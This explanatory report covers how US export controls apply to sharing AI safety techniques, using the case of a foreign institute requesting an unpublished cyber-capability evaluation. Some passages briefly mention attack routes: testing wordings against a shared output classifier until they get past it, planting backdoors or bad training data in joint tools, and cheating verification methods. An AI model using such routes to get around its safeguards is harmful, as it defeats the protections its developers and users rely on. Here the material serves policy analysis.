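# Export controls and release restrictions on AI safety and security techniques

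## The decision and the terms it uses

An export control is a law that requires exporters to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge to foreigners. Governments apply such controls to weapons and to things with both civil and military uses, such as encryption and advanced chips. AI safety and security techniques are the methods researchers use to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities and protect them from theft or tampering. These techniques don't fit neatly under export controls, because a foreign developer that learns them may build stronger systems as well as safer ones. Governments therefore have to decide whether to restrict them, and laboratories have to decide what to publish, share or keep private.

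Suppose a US laboratory has written a test of whether an AI model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The test package includes tasks, a scoring program, instructions for getting the best possible performance from a model, and the scores of the laboratory's own models. The laboratory has published none of it. A government-backed institute abroad asks for the whole package so that it can test the models companies in its own country are building.

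The instructions are probably the most sensitive part. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out that a technique for getting a model's best performance in a test can work just as well outside it. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which raised performance on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their reasoning models. The tasks and the scoring also carry a risk, because a developer who wants a model to be good at attacks can use them to measure progress. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the US research organisation RAND, adds that a developer could train a model on such a test and so give it the ability the test was meant to detect. Refusing also carries a risk, because without the test the institute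 may approve a model that it should have stopped.

At least four parties may have a say in the decision. The laboratory owns the test and can refuse, send part of it or publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), may require a licence. A security agency is involved if the tasks contain classified information, or if the government paid for the research and kept a right to review the results before publication. The institute's own government may limit what it can accept or what findings it can send back, and BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, states that complying with US rules does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law. One US office cannot always decide for the others, because the State Department controls military items and the Energy Department controls technology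 for producing special nuclear material. A test about nuclear weapons could therefore go to a different office from a test about cyberattacks.

### Terms

The examples in the table continue the case of the cyber test where they can.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A method, tool, dataset or body of know-how that people use to align, evaluate or secure AI systems, as distinct from a model or a chip | The cyber test, including the skill of running it well |
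| Foreign party | A foreign government, company, institute or person, including a foreign national working inside the country | The institute abroad, or a visiting researcher in the laboratory's own office |
| Release | Making a technique available to someone who did not have it, by publication, transfer, teaching or access | An engineer explains the scoring method on a video call |
| Export | Sending an item out of the country by any means | The laboratory emails the test files to the institute |
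| Deemed export | Giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country, which US law treats as an export to that person's country | The visiting researcher reads controlled source code on a colleague's screen |
| Licence | Authority from BIS for an export that would otherwise be unlawful | BIS approves a transfer to the institute |
| Licence exception | A standing permission to export a controlled item without a licence if the exporter meets stated conditions | License Exception ENC, which covers many encryption products |
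| Capability externality | A gain in general AI performance that comes as a side effect of a safety technique | Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it better behaved and also more useful |

US law uses some of these words more narrowly. Under BIS rules, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares either in speech or writing. Unclassified technology or software that anyone can obtain without restriction counts as "published" and generally falls outside the EAR, with exceptions for some encryption software and some files for making firearms. A laboratory might therefore need a licence to send its test to one foreign institute but not to post the same test publicly on the internet.

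"Technique" is also broader than the legal term "technology", which BIS defines as information necessary for the development, production, use or upkeep of an item. The scoring program in the example is software, and a written guide to running it may well be technology. Advice on how a new safety institute should organise its staff is probably neither, in which case the EAR do not apply to it.

The deemed export rule can apply to people who don't think of themselves as exporters. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gives the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shares AI prompts containing controlled biological information with a Canadian colleague. The law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. The export is treated as going to the country where the recipient most recently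 took citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign citizen who holds permanent residency in the United States is not a "foreign person" under the rule.

### Chips, weights, access and techniques

A government can require a licence for a technique, a chip, a model's weights or access to a running model, and it can impose any of these requirements without the others.

Officials can count chips as exporters ship them, but how the chips are used is harder to track. The law firm WilmerHale recounts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS's interim final rule of November 2026 departs from that advice and restricts what foreign data centres may do with certain chips after they arrive.

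A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how it responds. In January 2025 BIS added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the new entry, 4E091, applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ computer operations and did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or accompanying code. So even before the entry was removed, a safety method used on a controlled model could fall outside it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider rule containing the entry, and the November 2026 rule rescinded that wider rule, which removed the only listed control on model weights.

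A user with access to a running model can send prompts and receive answers without receiving the weights. The Commerce Department restricted this kind of access in June 2026 by sending a letter that required Anthropic to get licences before offering two of its models to any foreign person, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

A technique may be only a few pages of text or an hour's explanation. The sender keeps it after sharing it, and the transfer cannot be undone. In practice, one request can involve more than one of the categories. If the foreign institute wants to check that it is running the cyber test correctly, the obvious way is to run it on the laboratory's own model and compare scores. A restriction on access to that model would then apply, even if the test itself can be shared freely.

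### Two designs of export control

One design for export controls is a list of items. The government describes items by their technical features, gives each description a number (in the United States, an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN), and attaches licence requirements that vary with the destination. An exporter compares the item with the description and looks up the requirements for the country. In the other design, the requirements depend on who will use an item and for what, so the exporter has to find out about the recipient.

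The November 2026 rule requires licences for certain listed computing items bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also creates a worldwide rule about use, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. An exporter needs a licence for listed chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power, to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a group of countries under US arms embargo that includes China. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and infers that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts.

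Rules about use can also apply to items that are not on any control list. US regulators label an item "EAR99" if it is subject to the EAR but not on the control list, and it can still require a licence if the recipient or purpose is prohibited. BIS also directly restricts certain activities of US persons, wherever they are, that relate to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, missiles, or some military-intelligence uses.

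Neither design suits the cyber test very well. A list entry would need a description that covers this test but not the many harmless ones. BIS could describe weights by the number of operations used in training, but evaluations have no obvious equivalent. A rule about use avoids that problem, but the same institute could use the files to examine a model one day and give them to a company that trains on them the next. If the laboratory publishes the test, there is no particular recipient whose use can be checked.

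No AI safety technique is named as a controlled item in BIS's *Part 734*, in Mondaq's account of the January 2025 control on weights, or among the new requirements that Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) sets out for the November 2026 rule. Part 734 defines the scope of the EAR, but the controlled items are listed in the Commerce Control List, in part 774, and other governments keep their own lists. Any of those lists could still name such a technique.

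A technique can also fall under an entry without being named in it. BIS defines "intrusion software" by function, as software designed to evade a computer's monitoring tools or defeat its defences, which then extracts or alters data or makes the machine run instructions from outside. A laboratory whose cyber test includes working attack code has to check the test against definitions like this one, whatever the laboratory calls it. There is little guidance for such cases. Bucknall and colleagues studied how universities and companies vet foreign cooperation and found that few of the usual tools, such as checks against sanctions lists and the Commerce Control List, address the risks specific to a given technology.

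### The main positions

The argument for sharing starts from the fact that an accident in one country can harm people in another. If a Chinese system fails badly enough, Americans suffer too, so the United States has a selfish reason to make it safer, much as it once helped the Soviet Union with locks for nuclear weapons.

Those who favor withholding safety methods reply that these methods also raise capability, and that a leading country may be giving away part of its lead by sharing them. RAND's commentary mentions interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers pursue it largely for safety, but it has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs.

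RAND calls it the "safer bet" to share only non-technical material, such as procedures for managing risk and reporting incidents. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a guide to unofficial talks between experts, would also include technical methods with low capability externalities, such as ways to detect when a system behaves anomalously. Bucknall and colleagues agree with RAND that sharing protocols is relatively low in risk, but they put verification research in the same group, even though verification (checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) is technical. Whether something is technical may therefore be a poor guide to how risky it is to share.

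A last group would leave methods open because it expects skilled researchers in a rival country to find most of them eventually. RAND concedes that this is partly true but answers that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, above all how much capability comes along with a given method and how much time a restriction buys. Both can differ from one technique to the next, so a single answer for all of "AI safety" is unlikely to be right. A decision-maker with a particular request on the desk does better to take the questions in this order:

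1. What would the technique hand over? If the cyber test turns out to contain no unusual instructions and no sensitive tasks, the remaining questions become much easier.
2. Does the law already require a licence? If it does, the laboratory cannot settle the matter alone.
3. How long would a restriction hold before the recipient found or built something equivalent?
4. Is a safer rival worth helping, given what the rival might do with a system that it trusts more?
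5. Which approval procedure should handle the request? Governments already run several, for encryption, for military information and for research on pathogens among others.
6. On what terms should the release go ahead? The laboratory could send the whole package or only the tasks, to this institute or to everyone, or it could keep the test at home and offer to run it on the institute's behalf.

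## What each kind of technique would give a foreign recipient

Most techniques that a foreign party might ask for are of six kinds: alignment training, interpretability, evaluations, safeguards on a running model, protection of model weights, and methods for verifying agreements. In each case the sender hands over some mixture of text, code, data and advice. The mixture matters because a recipient usually learns less from a paper than from a week with the engineer who wrote it. Claims about what a recipient could do with each kind, and what it would learn about the sender, are mostly inferred from how the techniques work, not from records of past transfers.

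### Six kinds of technique

Alignment training changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its weights. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on human ratings mentioned earlier. A sender could hand over a paper, the training code, the ratings and advice from the people who ran the process. The ratings would probably reveal the most, since they show which answers the laboratory preferred and what its model was getting wrong. A recipient could use the whole package to build a more useful commercial product without considering safety.

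Interpretability research produces papers, analysis code and sometimes data about a particular model's internals. A recipient could use the methods to look for hidden faults in its own models, or use the findings to design better ones. If anyone can download the model studied, the data reveal little about the sender, but a detailed analysis of a proprietary model could show how many layers it has and how its parts fit together.

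Evaluations vary more than any other kind of technique in what they would reveal to a recipient. The scores from the cyber test described earlier would show how capable the laboratory's models are, and the tasks would show which dangers the laboratory looks for and, by omission, which ones it doesn't. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that many evaluations, such as tests of whether a model produces false or biased content, need no sensitive information.

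The safeguards on a running model include output classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's answers and block prohibited ones. The recipient would get the classifier, the examples of acceptable and forbidden answers used to train it, and advice on keeping false alarms down. A recipient government could retrain the classifier on other examples to censor political speech. It could also test wordings on the classifier until some got past, then try those on the sender's products. The examples are themselves a risk, because a good set includes the dangerous information the classifier is meant to block, such as answers about explosives.

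Protecting weights is mostly computer security: encryption, restricted access, and hardware that stores the keys. These techniques add almost nothing to what a recipient's models can do, but they make the models harder to steal and perhaps harder to inspect. A sender that shares them risks revealing its own defences. Bucknall and colleagues say that a laboratory's specific measures have to stay confidential, but they see room for joint standards, including ways for an outsider to confirm that security is adequate without seeing the weights. They mention cryptography as a precedent, because countries agreed on standards through international bodies while keeping their own implementations secret.

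Methods for verifying agreements can check more than computing power, for instance whether a developer trained a model on a certain dataset. The sender may hand over software, a hardware design or a written inspection procedure. A recipient that knows the method in detail can cheat it more easily. Inspecting a data centre may also reveal what hardware it contains, where that hardware is vulnerable and what security systems surround it.

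### Three routes from safety to capability

Karson Elmgren, who wrote the RAND commentary, describes three routes by which a safety technique can improve a rival's AI.

In direct dual use, a technique works equally well for another purpose without any changes. RLHF, for example, trains a model towards whatever the raters reward. Elmgren observes that raters can use the same procedure to reward support for freedom and equality or adherence to Chinese Communist Party ideology.

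Repurposing takes some extra work, as when a developer trains a model on the tasks in the cyber test.

When a safety technique yields insight, the recipient may use only a discovery that came out of it, rather than the technique itself. Interpretability findings, for example, led to more efficient model designs. Elmgren notes that the resulting models are no safer but are easier to build with limited resources, which helps Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips.

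Each route calls for different precautions. A laboratory can limit repurposing by not releasing the tasks. It can't do much about direct dual use in RLHF, because the same training serves both purposes. Insight is the hardest to screen for, because a reviewer would have to guess which finding will suggest a better design to someone else. There is at least one case where a finding did this.

### From induction heads to a faster language model

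*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, March 2022), mostly by researchers at Anthropic, studied how language models learn from the text in their prompts. The researchers gave safety as their motive, since people who understand a model's internal structures may be able to fix its problems more systematically and foresee new ones. They examined attention heads, the components that let a transformer (the design behind most language models) use earlier words when it predicts the next one. Some of these, which they called induction heads, make B more likely after A if B followed A earlier in the text. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely to come next.

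Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. They analysed 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled a head. They considered the evidence strong for small models without certain standard components but mainly correlational for large ones.

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) at Stanford and the University at Buffalo put the idea to a different use in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. They were working on state space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing every word with every other. These models need less computation on long texts, but they were worse at language than transformers. To find out why, the group tested them on two toy tasks, citing Olsson and colleagues for the claim that such tasks explain most of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt.

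In one of the tasks, a model reads a sequence of 30 symbols and must name the symbol that followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. A small attention-based model got 100% of these right. Two existing state space designs got 35.6% and 6.8%, where guessing would give 5%. Fu and colleagues concluded that these designs lacked the ability to remember what followed a particular event and to compare distant parts of a sequence. They then built a new layer, H3, to do both, and it also scored 100%. H3 combines a component that stores recent symbols with another that can hold a symbol for the rest of the sequence, and it multiplies signals to make the comparisons.

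The improvement carried over to real text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 125 million parameters on the same amount of data and obtained these results:

| Model | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Earlier state space designs | 24.9 and 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

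Their hybrid models also generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

Interpretability deserves only part of the credit. The speed came from the state space approach and from separate engineering work on how the calculations run on chips. The toy tasks weren't entirely new either, since *Zoology* (2023) cites tests of neural networks on a very similar recall task from 2014 onwards. The safety research added a reason to think that this kind of recall mattered for language models, which gave designers a target.

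Later researchers have continued in the same direction. *Zoology* describes "mechanistic design" as a line of work that uses interpretability findings to devise new architectures, and *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) calls the recall task a popular way to assess them that takes relatively little compute. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) examined how several designs perform recall internally. They found that Mamba, a later state space model, performs induction through short convolutions, which combine neighbouring symbols, rather than through its state space component. This finding gives designers a better idea of which part to keep.

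This case involved no foreign rival, only American academics who read a public paper and published their own results, with code. Still, a Chinese laboratory would have good reason to want findings of this sort. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the team behind the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi models, describes a more efficient form of attention that cuts one large use of memory by up to 75% and generates text up to six times as fast on very long inputs. According to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, Moonshot's K3 model uses it in three of every four attention layers. The report presents the design as an extension of an earlier architecture, so it is evidence that such a laboratory values efficiency, not that the design drew on interpretability research.

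### Measuring capability externalities

The H3 case shows that a safety finding can contribute to capability, but one case can't show how often or by how much. Researchers could measure a capability externality directly by applying a safety technique to a model and comparing its general performance before and after. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined the question less directly, by testing whether models that are more capable in general also do better on safety benchmarks.

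Ren and colleagues started with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, on subjects from mathematics to medicine. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the models differ most, to reduce the results to one capabilities score per model. That score captured about 71% of the variation. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capabilities score, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

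| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Three jailbreak tests | It resists attempts to get around its refusals | −28.4% to −42.8% |
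| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with general capability. This supports Elmgren's worry about RLHF, since a method that makes people prefer a model's answers is hard to distinguish from one that makes the model better overall. Resistance to jailbreaks looks much more separable from general capability, which somewhat favors sharing safeguards.

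But a correlation between models doesn't show what a technique does. Larger models may do better on truthfulness simply because they do better on most things, so a method for making a model truthful wouldn't necessarily improve its mathematics. In the study, for example, one common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while another had 20.1%. Yet Ren and colleagues accept that even the first may isolate calibration when researchers use it to compare methods on a single model.

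They also left out interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks, and they didn't look at weight protection or the verification of agreements. The figures therefore don't apply to the insight route. They are also out of date, since the models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which current systems have long surpassed. There may be a newer study using models from 2025 or 2026, but none is easy to find.

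The H3 experiment comes closer to a direct measurement, because Fu and colleagues held model size and the amount of training data constant. But they measured the effect of the new layer, and nobody can say how much of the three or four points of perplexity is due to the research on induction heads. A laboratory considering a request might do better to run the before-and-after test on one of its own models.

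### Four risks and four areas of research

A sender risks more than giving a rival better AI. Bucknall and colleagues list four risks of cooperating on AI safety research, but don't claim the list is complete.

- Cooperation could advance the global frontier, meaning what the best AI systems anywhere can do. A country that wanted to be the only one to benefit would object to this, and in some cases the danger might be a reason for nobody to do the research.
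- It could advance a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's, either through the results or through the knowledge and resources that partners share along the way.
- It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology. To estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do, for example, partners might need to know in detail how a country's digital infrastructure works.
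- It could give a partner an opening to cause harm, such as planting a backdoor (a concealed way into a system) in a jointly built tool.

They assessed four areas of research against these risks, with ratings that run from "minimal" to "moderate".

Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents, were rated minimal on all four because they mostly codify what every party already knows, and writing them doesn't require access to anyone else's AI systems. Standard-setting is still partly political, since states and companies have used it to promote their own interests.

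Bucknall and colleagues rate both capability risks as minimal for verification research. Verification confirms a claim about a system without improving it, and the parties can limit it to claims about properties they all know about. The researchers compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. They rate the other two risks as minimal to moderate. Developing a hardware check may require detailed knowledge of a country's chips, and a partner could build in a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying people to find flaws.

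Infrastructure, which includes computing clusters and research software, received the worst ratings. It rated minimal to moderate on the capability risks and moderate on the other two, because people can use a cluster for almost anything and a partner could tamper with it. But general software for running evaluations, such as the UK institute's *Inspect*, probably gives away little.

Evaluations were rated a moderate risk for exposing sensitive information and a minimal to moderate risk on everything else. The main concern about capability is their instructions for getting a model's best performance. A hard test can also attract developers who want a high score, which could be good if the test measures safety.

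Verification and protocols are rated the safest to share because both can stay largely within what the parties already know. The differences are not large, since no area rated worse than moderate on any risk, and Bucknall and colleagues say their ranking is no reason to avoid cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations. They didn't set out to weigh the benefits, so a low risk rating means only that an area is comparatively safe to share.

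Bucknall and colleagues reached all of these ratings by reasoning from game theory, historical examples and their knowledge of the field. They did not measure what any recipient had gained from a transfer. The areas they rated are also so broad that a test for biased language gets the same rating as a test of whether a model will help with nerve agents.

### Questions about weapons

Evaluations of whether a model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons are a special case, because a recipient can learn harmful information just by reading the questions, without training a model on them.

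A test of whether a model could help someone develop weapons has to separate models that could help from models that only sound knowledgeable. Its questions therefore focus on difficult steps that a search engine won't solve, and a collection of them shows where the obstacles lie. The grading key may be more useful to a recipient, since it contains the right answers and perhaps the usual mistakes, with reasons why they fail. Experts will also have checked the key, whereas someone assembling weapons information from scattered sources has no reliable way to check it.

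If government weapons scientists helped write the test, a foreign expert could also learn something about what those scientists know from the questions they included and the ones they avoided. Bucknall and colleagues say more generally that evaluations in CBRN and cyber can involve a great deal of specialist knowledge, and that collaborating on them risks passing it on.

Withholding the tests has a drawback, though, which probably grows as models improve. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models knew considerably more of the biological, chemical and cyber material in WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). Proxy questions are easier to share than questions about actual weapons, but a model's score on them doesn't show how much it could help with an actual weapon. The law may treat CBRN questions differently from other tests, and a test can be run without handing over its questions,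 but neither changes how sensitive the content is.

### The six kinds compared

Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations and verification directly. They discussed standards for protecting weights in the protocols category and monitoring systems in the infrastructure category, but did not rate either separately. They did not rate alignment training or interpretability. An asterisk in the table marks an inference that goes beyond their ratings.

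| Kind of technique | Advances the global frontier | Advances a rival relative to the leader | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Moderate: it often makes models more useful* | Moderate: data and advice save a rival time* | Minimal* | Minimal/moderate: a partner could plant bad training data* |
| Interpretability | Minimal/moderate: a few findings lead to better designs* | Minimal/moderate, or more if the findings are unpublished* | Minimal* | Minimal, unless the partner gets access to a proprietary model* |
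| Evaluations | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate | Moderate (higher for CBRN question sets*) | Minimal/moderate |
| Safeguards | Minimal* | Minimal* | Moderate: the examples may contain dangerous answers* | Moderate: the recipient can search for ways past them* |
| Protection of weights | Minimal* | Minimal* | Minimal for shared standards, moderate for a laboratory's actual defences* | Moderate: the recipient may find weak points* |
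| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal/moderate | Minimal/moderate |

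## When existing law already requires a licence

Under US export law, the need for a licence depends mainly on whether the information is public, how the control list describes it and who will receive it. How much it would help the recipient matters only indirectly, so a technique that would greatly help a rival may need no licence, while a fairly ordinary one may need approval from two agencies. An exporter must answer seven questions under the EAR.

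| Question | Where in the EAR | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item subject to the EAR? | Section 734.3 | The exporter goes on to the other questions |
| Is it published, or the result of fundamental research? | Sections 734.7 and 734.8 | It falls outside the EAR |
| Is it technology "required" for a listed item? | Section 772.1 | It may share that item's controls |
| Does a control-list entry describe it? | Part 774 | It may need a licence, depending on the destination |
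| Does the recipient or the intended use trigger a requirement? | Part 744 | It needs a licence even if no entry fits |
| Will a foreign national in the United States receive technology or source code? | Section 734.13 | This counts as an export to that person's country |
| Has BIS sent an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that a particular export now needs a licence? | Several sections of part 744 | The company needs a licence for whatever the letter covers |

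### What falls under the EAR

The EAR apply to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere else, with some exclusions. The main ones are for public information and for items that another agency, such as the State Department or the Energy Department, controls exclusively. An unpublished evaluation written in California is therefore subject to the EAR. But BIS warns exporters not to confuse being subject to the EAR with needing a licence, which depends on other parts of the rules.

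An evaluation written abroad can also be subject to the EAR if it incorporates enough US software or technology that would itself need a licence for the destination. The usual threshold is 25% of the product's value, or 10% for destinations under the strictest US restrictions. Most safety software probably contains no such content, so a British institute that builds on an American evaluation tool will rarely make its own product subject to the EAR.

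### Published work and fundamental research

According to BIS, the exclusion for published material also covers unpublished manuscripts, datasets and algorithms that a researcher sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, if the researcher intends to make them public once they are accepted. A US team that plans to publish a paper on jailbreak defences can therefore send the draft to a co-author in Beijing without a licence.

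Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The definition isn't limited to universities, so a company's safety team can qualify. But if the company decides to keep a result to itself, even out of caution, that result becomes subject to the EAR.

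Research keeps the exclusion despite a short delay to protect patent rights or a sponsor's check that the paper won't reveal the sponsor's proprietary information. Research that a laboratory voluntarily submits to the US government for review also counts as intended for publication once the laboratory releases it in line with the review. BIS does not list a laboratory's own hazard review among these reviews. Researchers waiting for their employer's permission aren't yet free to publish, so their results probably remain subject to the EAR until the employer grants it.

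Section 734.10 has a separate exclusion for unlisted technology and software, and some listed encryption items, that people release while developing a standard they intend to publish. Companies from several countries could use it to write a common procedure for testing models or securing weights. Sharing a listed item at a standards meeting would not bring it under the exclusion unless it was in one of the categories that BIS names.

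### Technology and control-list entries

A technique can come under the control list if it is "required" for one of the many goods on it. BIS limits "required" to the portion of technology or software that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance, characteristics or functions. In its example, a product is on the list if it operates at 400 MHz or above. Three production methods can only get it to 399 MHz, and adding two more gets it to 400 MHz or above. Only the two additional methods are "required" technology.

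This definition excludes a good deal of safety work. Suppose engineers design a counter that records how many calculations a listed AI chip performs, so that inspectors can verify a limit on training. The counter does not contribute to the processing performance for which BIS lists the chip, so its design is probably not "required" technology for the chip. If the counter encrypts its records, the engineers would still have to check the encryption entries.

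Other entries can cover the content of a test. Those on encryption and intrusion software matter most for cyber evaluations. For biology, entry 1E001 on the Commerce Control List includes technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins. Section 742.2 of the EAR requires a licence to export that technology to any country, including Canada. A laboratory may therefore need a licence to send biological test material even to a close ally.

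If no entry fits, the technique is EAR99 and usually needs no licence. That can change quickly, because BIS has a series of temporary entries for items it wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. A laboratory that isn't sure can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. BIS cautions that exporters may not rely on either as a finding that an item is subject to the EAR, so a laboratory still has to work out for itself whether its material is excluded.

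### Recipients and uses

An unlisted technique can still need a licence because of who would receive it. Part 744 of the EAR restricts exports to organisations on the Entity List, which names parties that the US government regards as acting against its security or foreign policy interests. It also restricts exports to military users. For Russian and Belarusian military users, the restriction covers every item subject to the EAR, but for Chinese military users it covers only the items on a separate list. An EAR99 evaluation could therefore go to most Chinese universities without a licence, but not to the ones on the Entity List.

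Under the broader rules on military intelligence, BIS can require a licence for any item subject to the EAR if it sees an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence organisation in China or certain other countries will get the item. A government-backed institute may test commercial models and also advise the army, so a laboratory would need to ask which part of the institute will hold the files.

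*Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, in the 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits exporting any item subject to the EAR without a licence if the exporter knows that someone will use it to design, make or stockpile such weapons. Testing a model's safeguards is not that kind of use, but BIS can still require a licence by notice if it thinks there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a weapons programme.

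The rules can also restrict Americans from passing on a technique that is not subject to the EAR. PocketLaw's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* reproduces a rule under which prohibited "support" includes sending an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, when the sender knows it will serve one of the listed weapons or military-intelligence uses.

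### Foreign colleagues and letters from BIS

Releasing technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, known as a deemed export, needs a licence only if sending it to that person's country would need one. Laboratories can therefore usually share EAR99 material with foreign employees without a licence. The same principle applies abroad. If an allied institute shows controlled US technology to an employee from a third country, BIS treats this as a re-export to that country. There are exceptions for some permanent employees, including those who are nationals only of certain close US partners and others whose employer meets conditions such as screening for contacts with arms-embargoed countries.

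An is-informed letter can immediately impose a licence requirement on an export that didn't need a licence before. BIS lists nine provisions of part 744 under which it can give this notice, and an exporter who receives it while a shipment is on its way must stop the shipment. Under the section on activities of US persons, BIS can give notice orally and follow it with a written notice within two working days. An exporter who has received no letter must still meet the ordinary licence requirements. According to WilmerHale, the November 2026 rule added another is-informed provision.

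Letters are quick, but others cannot easily learn from them. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was unpublished, and National Law Review reports that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules. A second laboratory with a similar model could not have looked up the requirement or the reasons for it. BIS would also have difficulty using letters against a method that is already public, because most of these provisions concern items subject to the EAR.

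### Arms and nuclear rules

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover items on the US Munitions List, which includes conventional weapons, chemical and biological agents adapted for warfare, and some articles related to nuclear weapons. The ITAR also control "technical data", which includes information required to design, produce, operate or test such an article. A question about the symptoms of nerve agent poisoning is unlikely to count as technical data, but an answer key that explains how to stabilise an agent for use in a munition might.

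A "defence service" is help given to a foreign person with designing, making, testing or using a defence article, including training. AI safety researchers could provide one without sending any files, for example by teaching a foreign defence ministry how to make the model in its targeting system more reliable. Lawyers commonly read the definition as covering even help that uses only public information. The safety purpose of the advice would not exempt it.

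The ITAR exclude information in the public domain, but their provision on fundamental research covers only accredited US institutions of higher learning. A company laboratory that relies on the broader exclusion in the EAR can't assume it has the same protection under the ITAR. Most technical data also needs State Department approval even when the recipient is an ally, though there are exemptions for Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. BIS advises that a laboratory unsure which rules apply can ask the State Department for a formal determination.

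Nuclear information has the strictest regime. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" to include all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data, so people often call it "born secret". On this reading, a private company could create Restricted Data by writing a sufficiently detailed test question. It's unclear how far the government could enforce this against a private author. In 1979 it sued the magazine *The Progressive* over an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the courts settled the question.

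The Energy Department's rules in part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations cover assistance to foreign nuclear programmes, including transfers of technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. They exclude public information, and the requirements for anything else depend partly on the destination. A set of nuclear questions can therefore fall under two sets of rules, because questions on weapon design may be Restricted Data while questions on enrichment may fall under part 810.

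### The rise and removal of entry 4E091

In January 2025, BIS added entry 4E091, a control on model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes 4E091 as the first export control of its kind.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations included any later fine-tuning, so a laboratory could not have taken a model off the list by giving it extra safety training. Output classifiers also have weights, but they are usually far too small to reach the threshold. According to Mondaq, BIS believed no existing model met the terms of the entry when it was issued but expected some to do so soon.

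The entry required a licence for every destination, and BIS would presume that it should refuse one for all but a group of favoured countries. A related rule extended the control to weights produced abroad with certain US-regulated chips or computers. BIS excluded many models built on published weights, as well as any unpublished model trained with fewer operations than the largest published one. The control would therefore have loosened each time a developer anywhere released a larger open model.

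None of this was tested, because BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply. The text stayed in the regulations, though, and BIS's online copy of part 734 still included the rule on foreign-produced weights in August 2026. A careful company lawyer therefore had to deal with a rule that nobody was enforcing.

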